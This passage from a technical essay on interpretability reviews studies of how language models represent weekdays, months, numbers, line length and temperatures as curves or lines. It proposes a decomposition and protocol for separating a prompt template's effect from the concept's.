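A step in the output isn't proof of discrete states either. Suppose that the difference between the logits for Tuesday and Monday rises steadily from −10 to 10 as the activation moves from one day to the other. If s is the fraction of the distance covered, the probability of Tuesday, compared with Monday alone, is

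1 / (1 + exp(−10(2s − 1))).

The probability rises from 10% to 90% within the middle 22% of the path, although the logit difference changes evenly. If the difference ran only from −3 to 3, the same rise would take 73% of the path. The step-like changes that Gupta and colleagues measured inside the network are better evidence, because they occur before the model converts logits into probabilities.

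The studies also agree on the clusters for the days of the week and disagree only about the space between those clusters. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which summarizes work by Wurgaft and colleagues, describes seven clusters in a circle, in both the activations and the outputs.

### How Llama adds months

Neither study shows that the model calculates by moving round a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same model with almost the same questions, such as "what month is six months after August?" It found that Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

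They used a form of patching that searches for a small set of directions whose replacement changes the answer as predicted. In layer 18, at the last token, the model combined the month with the number to be added. They could not reliably recover the circle of answers at that token until layers 22–25, so the circle seems to be a result of the calculation rather than its mechanism.

Patching between different kinds of question gives more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant directions of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. A patch from the August question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Patches from month questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The model therefore still represented the total in layer 18 and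 had not yet converted it into a month.

The model does use circles for these totals, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as in the number helix, rather than 12. Weekdays, clock hours and ordinary addition rely on the same mechanism, which includes 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching those neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

This result narrows what the other weekday experiments show. The circle at the starting day gives later layers the identity of that day, which explains why Engels and colleagues could change the answer by editing that circle. The circle in layer 28 represents the finished answer, which explains why Wurgaft and colleagues could change the output by steering along it. Between the two circles, the model adds ordinary numbers. David and Fomin also leave open what role the ring plays in their scrambled calendar.

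### One direction from a curve

For some tasks, the model may need only a single direction within the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The prompt gave an example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by "The maximum of {first} and {second} is".

In layer 13, the activations at the first number formed a curve in a PCA plot. Hindupur and colleagues then searched for one direction that would control the answer. In one example, the model read the numbers 12 and 61. They changed the activation at 12 along this direction alone, to match a run with 99 and 61, and the model answered 12.

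One would expect this odd answer if the model finds which position holds the larger number and then copies the number there. After the patch, the model treated the first number as the larger one, but the number in the text was still 12. In 94% of held-out cases with two-digit numbers, the patch produced the predicted first digit. The patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any part of the curve outside that direction.

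The next steps are also largely linear. An attention head copies the first number's size to the token of the second number. There the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.08), so a straight line in their plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 do much of the comparison. Some of them respond only to particular ranges of numbers, and later neurons combine their results. With three numbers, the model again uses one direction for each.

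Hindupur and colleagues say their patches show that these directions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A search for a direction can also find one that works only on its training examples. With 16 examples, accuracy was 100% in training but only 69% on new cases, so they used 128.

The patching tests also left out close comparisons, since the values were always more than 10 apart and began with different digits. A rough sense of size is enough to compare 61 and 99. But the model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers, and the rest of the curve might help it compare close ones such as 54 and 57.

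### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a task in which a model does use a curve. To predict whether the next token is a line break in text with a fixed line width, the model must track the number of characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of the variance in six principal components. Even so, a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985.

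Removing these components made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line, even when limited to the six components. These results show that the model uses the subspace, but not yet that it needs the curve.

The evidence for the curve comes from the attention heads that detect the end of a line. A head measures how well two vectors match by transforming them and taking their dot product. In a simplified version, the character count is an angle i on a circle and the line width is an angle k. If the head rotates the first vector by ε before taking the dot product, the result is

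cos(i + ε) cos k + sin(i + ε) sin k = cos(k − i − ε).

The dot product is largest when k − i = ε, so the head responds most strongly when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the character count i and the line width k were represented as lengths along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with both numbers and would not peak near the end of the line.

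Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its heads do something similar. Before the transformation, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but inside one of these heads, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Other heads had different offsets, and together they gave a precise estimate of the space left.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a line could not separate 150 counts clearly. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so on a line the largest count would need a much longer vector than the smallest. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

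The final decision needs much less curvature. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in subspaces that are nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't, much like the boundary in Qwen's number comparison. The same model therefore uses a strongly curved representation to detect a particular distance from the end of the line and a flatter one to decide which of two lengths is greater.

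### Different tasks, different parts of the shape

These results make sense if the model uses only the part of a representation that each task requires. In the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described, position along the axis gives a number's size, and the circles give information about its digits. Choosing the larger of two numbers requires only the size, while computing an exact sum also requires the digits. The findings of Hindupur and Feucht fit this division, but one team studied Qwen and the other Llama, so a difference between the models could also explain the results. A cleaner test would run both tasks on the same numbers in one model, patching only the size direction and then only the circles.

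The same reasoning applies to the endings that researchers add to a template for a steering test. When "They are 42 years old." continues with "They are", the model can choose between "young" and "old" from a rough position on a line. If the ending were "Next year they will be", the model would need the exact age. Steering along one direction might work for the first ending and fail for the second, even though the activations at the first full stop are identical. Without an ending, the sentence sets no task, so a steering test may have no answer to change.

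## Separating the template from the concept

To separate the sentence's share of a shape from the concept's, a researcher can put the same values into several sentences and split each activation into parts. For template t and value v,

h(t, v) = μ + α(t) + β(v) + γ(t, v) + noise.

- **μ** is the average activation over all templates and values.
- **α(t)** is the template effect, the distance and direction from μ to the average for template t. It moves all the values alike.
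- **β(v)** is the value effect, from μ to the average for value v over all the templates. Together, these averages trace the average shape.
- **γ(t, v)** is the template-value interaction, which is whatever the first three terms leave over for that combination of sentence and value.
- **Noise** comes from incidental details, such as the name in "{name} is {age} years old."

The split is unique because α averages to zero over templates, β averages to zero over values, and γ averages to zero over either. A model computes the same activation for the same prompt, so noise appears only when the researcher varies something besides the template and value. With one prompt per combination of template and value, the effect of that noise ends up in γ, so estimating it separately requires at least two.

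With only one template, subtracting the average over the values removes μ and α(t) and leaves β(v) + γ(t, v). These two terms can't be separated using data from that template, even with more values, because each value gives only their sum.

Statisticians call this an analysis of variance, and interpretability researchers have begun to use it. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits last-token activations for prompts with three varying inputs into a mean, a term for each input and terms for their interactions, then studies the shapes the interactions form. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies the method to outputs, using the log-probability of the correct answer. It finds an interaction between fact and task that is significant, measured against the variation across paraphrases, at every stage of training tested. If the model stored facts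 in a form that served every task equally well, the log-probability would be just a fact term plus a task term.

### An arch under each template and a line on average

Suppose that three ages give these activations under two templates:

| Age | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 50 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 80 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

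Each template alone gives an arch, one opening downwards and the other upwards. The average is a straight line.

The mean of all six points is (0, 0), so μ is zero and β is the last column. The two values of α are the template averages, (0, ⅓) and (0, −⅓). Under template A, the interaction for age 50 is (0, 1) − (0, ⅓) = (0, ⅔), and for the other two ages it is (0, −⅓). Under template B, the interactions have the opposite signs.

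All six points have a squared length of 1, so the total is 6. The value effect contributes 4 of this, the interaction 4/3 and the template effect 2/3. Value therefore explains 2/3 of the variance, interaction 2/9 and template 1/9.

The line can reasonably be called the concept's shape, because the first coordinate gives the age under both templates and a probe trained on one works perfectly on the other. But the two arches also have the same distances between ages. Under either template, 50 is √2 away from both 20 and 80, which are 2 apart. Averaging the activations first gives distances of 1, 1 and 2 instead. The interaction here is a reflection, which changes no distance within a template. A large γ can mean that the values have a new arrangement or that the same arrangement has been rotated or reflected, so it is worth computing distances both before and after averaging.

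A "template-independent" shape is always an average over a particular set of templates, so it also depends on which templates are in the set. Adding a third template that behaves like A moves the average for age 50 to (0, ⅓) and turns the line into a shallow arch.

Averaging across templates can hide structure that a model uses. Under template A, the second coordinate separates 50 from the other two ages, and a later layer could use it to answer a question about middle age. In the average, that coordinate is zero for all three ages. A linear probe trained on both templates together can't use it either, because its sign flips between them.

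The redefined calendars that David and Fomin gave to Gemma 31B are a real example of this. Averaging each day's activations over every possible scramble would remove any order among the days, because each day would be next to every other day equally often. The order would be entirely in γ, even though the model's answers follow that order.

The template effect often accounts for so much of the variance (97% in one of David and Fomin's experiments) that β and γ both look negligible. Removing α and comparing the shares of the other two is more informative, and gives 3/4 and 1/4 in the example. A few dimensions with very high variance can also dominate the totals. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which splits activations into the effect of a word, the effect of its class and their interaction, first divides each dimension by its standard deviation. It found that the interaction was larger than the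 effect of part of speech, but not larger than the effect of grammatical role.

The same study found that the interaction was not at right angles to the other two effects, so deleting the interaction's directions from a real model would probably remove part of the concept too. This problem does not arise in the example because value runs along the first coordinate and the interaction along the second, so deleting the second would leave a clean line.

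### What each design rules out

| Design | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| several neutral templates, averaged | one odd wording produced the shape | the templates may all be odd in the same way |
| training on some templates, testing on others | the probe relies on directions peculiar to its training sentences | the new sentences may be nearly the same as the old ones |
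| control text of equal length | extra words or a later position caused the change | the control words have meanings of their own |
| matched units | the shape depends on particular digits or one unit's name | both units may share a general number scale |
| shuffled labels | the method finds this shape in any data | the real labels may match something other than the concept |
| sentences from ordinary text | the shape exists only in artificial prompts | the value may go along with the topic |

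Averaging helps more when the templates differ more. If their interactions are uncorrelated, an average over twelve templates keeps about a twelfth of the interaction variance. Twelve sentences about the weather probably share much of their interaction, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part.

Control text matters because any added words can move activations, as the nonsense prefix did in the study of truth directions.

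Shuffling the labels can't produce a very small p-value when there are few of them. Seven days can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but a ring looks the same from any starting point and in either direction, so 14 of those orders describe the correct ring. As David and Fomin point out, some shuffles will therefore match the data as well as the true labels do, and p can't fall much below 0.003. With the three ages in the example, two of the six possible orders give the same line, so no result could be significant.

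*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) searches for a small set of directions that influences the tense a model uses after prompts like "In 1987, there". As controls, it compares the results with those from random directions and from a model with random weights, and tries numbers that aren't years. It also repeats the test with the prompt in capitals, which changes the tokens a lot but the context hardly at all. This checks whether the result depends on spelling, but is only a mild test of whether it holds for a new template.

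Ordinary text is the furthest from a template. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories that a language model wrote. They then searched 128,000 chats and 128,000 passages of web text for the places where each direction was most active, and another model judged whether the top candidates expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in all three families of models, and nearly all had at least 16. This shows that the strongest matches in ordinary text are often right, but not that the concepts are arranged the same way there as in the stories.

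Swapping values within real sentences, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays, has some of the benefits of both approaches. The context is natural, and topic can't explain the differences between days because every day appears in the same excerpts.

### Celsius, Fahrenheit and boiling water

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used matched prompts to test whether a model arranges phrases such as "icy water" and "boiling water" the same way as the temperatures they suggest. Their main model was the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

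Each concept's vector came from 72 neutral requests, each paired with two continuations, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't. For example, a request to read a kitchen thermometer might be followed by "The thermometer reads about 35°C" or by a sentence saying that no clear value was visible. The vector was the average activation for the continuations that expressed the concept minus the average for those that didn't, scaled to length one. This method produced vectors for 131 Celsius temperatures, 251 Fahrenheit temperatures and 18 water words.

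The Fahrenheit prompts reused the requests from the Celsius prompts, along with the continuations that had no temperature. Only the number and unit differed, so the wording of the requests can't explain a difference between the scales. The prompts about water contained no numeric temperatures, and the thermometer prompts contained no water words.

Cowley and colleagues then compared changes instead of single concepts. The change from x to y is

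m(x→y) = v(y) − v(x),

where v is the vector for a concept. They formed 49 changes from a colder water word to a warmer one, and the matching 49 changes in degrees. Within each set, they computed the cosine distance between every pair of changes. Finally, they took the rank correlation between the two tables of distances.

In layer 10, the correlation was 0.62 for both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Shuffling which water word went with which temperature gave an average correlation of 0.31 for Celsius and 0.30 for Fahrenheit, and 95% of shuffles gave less than 0.41 and 0.43, respectively.

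One might expect shuffled labels to give a correlation near zero. They don't because changes with a word in common are related whatever the words mean. Suppose that all the vectors are at right angles and have length one. Then

- two changes with the same starting point, x→y and x→z, have a cosine of ½;
- two changes in a chain, x→y and y→z, have a cosine of −½;
- two changes with no word in common have a cosine of 0.

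This pattern depends only on which changes share a word. Shuffling moves the words around but keeps the pattern, so it appears in both tables. In this extreme case the tables would match almost perfectly, even though neither set of vectors had any order. Real vectors are less extreme, but the study's evidence is still how far 0.62 is from about 0.3, not from zero. Cowley and colleagues also tested analogies, such as war and argument, for which the 95th percentile of the shuffled results was between 0.54 and 0.87.

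Using both Celsius and Fahrenheit helps to rule out the possibility that the minus sign separated cold from warm. Four of the water words, including "ice" and "snow", correspond to negative Celsius temperatures, but none corresponds to a negative Fahrenheit temperature, and the agreement was the same on both scales. Digit count is harder to rule out because the hottest temperatures have three digits on either scale.

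The correlation of 0.62 is between the water words and each scale, so it doesn't directly measure how well the scales match each other. Two sets of distances that each correlate at 0.62 with a third could correlate with each other at anywhere from −0.23 to 1. Correlating the Celsius table with the Fahrenheit table would measure this.

A further control would put the same numbers into sentences about pages or kilometres. Any ordered scale tends to produce a similar curve, and shuffling destroys the order, so almost any two ordered scales should beat the shuffled baseline when aligned end to end. Water words ordered by warmth might therefore match page counts about as well as they match degrees. Order can't explain every result in the study, since the words for war and argument also matched better than shuffled pairs and have no obvious order. But without this control, we can't tell from the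 temperature result whether the model relates boiling water to 100 degrees or only one ordered list to another.

The vectors for numbers are also weaker than those for words. When Cowley and colleagues added them to the model's activations, a judge scored from 0 to 2 how well each one produced its concept. The water words averaged between 1.09 and 1.70, depending on the layer, while Celsius averaged 0.19 to 0.50 and Fahrenheit 0.12 to 0.34. However, the agreement held in all nine layers tested, and in two models with 32 billion parameters.

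The two domains had similar arrangements, but a change in water words and its counterpart in degrees pointed in different directions, with an average cosine of only 0.07 or 0.08. A probe for "warmer" trained on thermometer readings would probably fail on water words, even though the two domains look alike when compared by distances. Tests on unseen templates and comparisons of shape can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same activations.

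### Places and dates after different prompts

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates the same distinction with an early test of several prompts. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines, through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict locations and dates. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe for places around the world explained 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude.

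They then put different text before each name:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|
| a question about the fact, such as the latitude and longitude of the place | little or none |
| a hint that the place is in the US or New York | little or none |
| ten random tokens | clearly worse |
| the name in capitals | worse, but less so |
| for headlines, reading a full stop added at the end | clearly better |

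Gurnee and Tegmark describe the representations as fairly robust to prompting. They recorded new activations for each prompt and trained a new probe on them, so their results show that location remained easy to extract, but not that it stayed in the same directions. A model that encoded latitude in a completely different direction after each question would still have passed this test. To test for shared directions, one would train the probe on bare names and apply it unchanged to names that follow a question.

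Gurnee and Tegmark tested the values more strictly, by leaving out one whole country at a time when training the probe. Otherwise, a probe could appear to have found a map when the model represents only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn a latitude for each country. For each place, their error measure is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error in the largest model from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Leaving out whole templates similarly tests whether a probe works on templates it was not trained on.

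### A probe that fails on a new prompt

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did leave out whole prompt conditions. They asked Qwen3 4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and told it to write out the steps on four lines before giving a verdict on the fifth. At each token before the verdict, they measured which answer the model favoured:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

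where each probability covers the full wording of an answer. A linear probe then had to predict δ from the activation in layer 21.

The three conditions were the original prompt, a prompt with new wording and new labels for the lines, and a prompt with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answers. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual δ on held-out problems.

| Tested on | Trained on the same condition | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
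|---|---|---|---|
| original prompt | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| new wording and line labels | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.444 |
| new answer words | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.728 |

With activations combined from several layers, the correlation for unseen wording was 0.378. A study that trained and tested its probe on all three conditions would have missed this drop and reported that the probe worked under every prompt.

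Zhang and colleagues conclude that the conditions share information about the answer but express it in different coordinates. They argue that a probe trained on all three would have failed if the information were absent, and that transfer would have succeeded if one fixed direction carried it. The second inference is sound, but success on pooled data is weaker evidence of sharing than it seems. Suppose δ lies along the first coordinate under one prompt and along the second under another, with the other coordinate at zero in each case. A probe that adds the two coordinates works perfectly on both prompts, even though the two encodings share nothing. The stronger evidence for sharing is that transfer stayed well above zero.

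The decomposition helps to locate the problem. A linear probe with weights w predicts

w·μ + w·α(t) + w·β(v) + w·γ(t, v).

The first two terms are constants for a single template, and adding a constant can't change a correlation, so a simple template effect can't explain the fall to 0.444. Part of the drop may still come from shifts at particular tokens, because Zhang and colleagues recorded every token before the verdict, and the new line labels put different words at those positions.

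Zhang and colleagues also tried an affine alignment that matched the overall distributions of activations in two conditions. It didn't restore transfer, and some correlations became negative. Cheng and Kriegeskorte had more success with affine maps between questions, but they fitted theirs to the same texts under both questions, which gives far more information about which activations correspond. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger alignment might work for their data too.

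### Relearning a direction from other templates

A third way to test robustness is to derive a direction separately from each template and compare the results. Wen, Yang and colleagues tried this in *SAFE-Dict* (2026) with models that control robots. They built a list of directions for concepts such as "knife" and "gasoline", and weakened those directions in the model's activations to prevent dangerous actions.

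For each concept, Wen and colleagues wrote several families of instructions, such as "move the knife to…" and "pick up the knife and…", and derived a direction from each family. They report that directions for the same concept under different templates were substantially more similar than directions for different concepts under the same template. If the directions mostly reflected the wording, the opposite would be true.

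They also rebuilt the whole list twice, once from each of two template families. With the first, attacks on the model succeeded 8.1% of the time and the model completed 75.6% of its tasks. With the second, the figures were 8.7% and 74.9%. These small differences are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the main results give a task success rate of only 59.2% for what is described as the same model and benchmark.

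All the templates in this test were commands to a robot that contained the word "knife", so the test covers a narrow range of contexts. The method of finding a direction is also unusual, because it uses the first principal component of the activations for a concept's sentences. Standard PCA removes what all the knife sentences have in common, so the component would describe how those sentences differ.

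Scherbakov and colleagues varied the text around their stories. They used five formats, from the bare story to a conversation in which a user requests it, and computed a direction in each format by taking the difference between the average activations for a concept and its opposite. In Qwen3 8B, the average cosine between directions from different formats was 0.92–0.97. Taking the difference removes any shift that a format gives to both sets of stories, so the high cosines mean that the interaction between format and concept was small. But every format used the same stories, and the researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each, where a short introduction is likely to have the most influence.

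The same study shows why a comparison of directions needs its own baseline. A direction computed from eight stories on each side ranked a random story about the concept above one about its opposite 81–93% of the time. Yet two such directions, computed from separate sets of stories in the same format, had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine was 0.91–0.93.

This is roughly what sampling error would produce. If each direction is the true one plus an independent error that shrinks with the number of stories n, the expected cosine is about

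1 / (1 + k/n).

A cosine of 0.43 at n = 8 gives k ≈ 10.6, which predicts a cosine of 0.92 at n = 128. So a cosine of 0.4 between templates might mean that the templates give different directions, or only that each direction was estimated from too few prompts. Dividing by the cosine between two independent samples from the same template roughly corrects for this noise. If that cosine is 0.43 for both templates, the corrected cosine between them is about 0.93.

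### A protocol for the Fahrenheit sentence

Bhalla and colleagues found a line for "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token in layer 19. The following experiment would test whether that line represents temperature in general or is specific to this sentence.

1. **Values.** Use every whole number from 1 to 120, because larger steps could hide a cycle of ten.
2. **Templates.** Write about twelve neutral sentences, half about the weather and half about other things, such as soup, bathwater and a thermostat. End them all with a full stop. Vary an incidental word, such as a place or a day, to measure noise.
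3. **Readout positions.** Record the number, the word "Fahrenheit" and the final full stop in every layer, with layer 19 as the main test. In some sentences, mention Fahrenheit before the number, since otherwise the activation at the number can't reflect the unit.
4. **Number control.** Put the same numbers into sentences of equal length about something else, such as "Today it's {n} pages of homework."
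5. **Unit control.** Repeat the sentences in Celsius for 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45 degrees, which are exactly 41, 50, 59 and so on up to 113 degrees Fahrenheit.
6. **Positive control.** Add an ending that should change the arrangement, such as a question about whether water would freeze. If the analysis finds no interaction even here, it isn't sensitive enough.
7. **Analysis.** Estimate α, β and γ. Train a probe on all but one template, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each template. Shuffle the temperatures in the same way across all templates and layers to get a baseline.
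8. **Ordinary text.** Find real sentences that give a temperature in Fahrenheit, replace the number with others from the list, and apply the probe from the templates without retraining it.

The unit control needs a measure of length because correlation can't distinguish the hypotheses. Fahrenheit is a linear function of Celsius, so evenly spaced numbers and evenly spaced temperatures give the same correlations. But the hypotheses imply different line lengths for the same nine temperatures. If the model represents warmth, the Celsius and Fahrenheit lines should be equally long. If it spaces the numbers evenly, the Fahrenheit line should be 1.8 times as long, since it covers 72 units instead of 40. If it spaces the numbers logarithmically, the Celsius line should be about 2.2 times as long, because 45 is nine times 5 while 113 is less than three times 41.

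| Outcome | Bearing on a template-independent line |
|---|---|
| the probe works about as well on left-out templates as on its own, and γ is small beside β | strong evidence for it |
| it works on left-out weather sentences but not on soup or bathwater | the line belongs to weather reports |
| each template gives a line, but probes don't transfer | the order is shared and the direction isn't |
| page counts lie along the same direction with the same spacing | the line is independent of the template, but it represents number |
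| Celsius and Fahrenheit lines have equal lengths, and page counts lie along another direction | strong evidence that the line represents temperature |
| the line appears at "outside" but not at the full stop or in the other sentences | strong evidence against it |

It would be best to fix the thresholds before running anything, for example by requiring the average correlation on left-out templates to be within 0.05 of the correlation on familiar ones. The full set of twelve templates, 120 values and two incidental words gives 2,880 short prompts, excluding controls, which is fewer than the 4,000 or so that Bhalla and colleagues used for their sentence about places.
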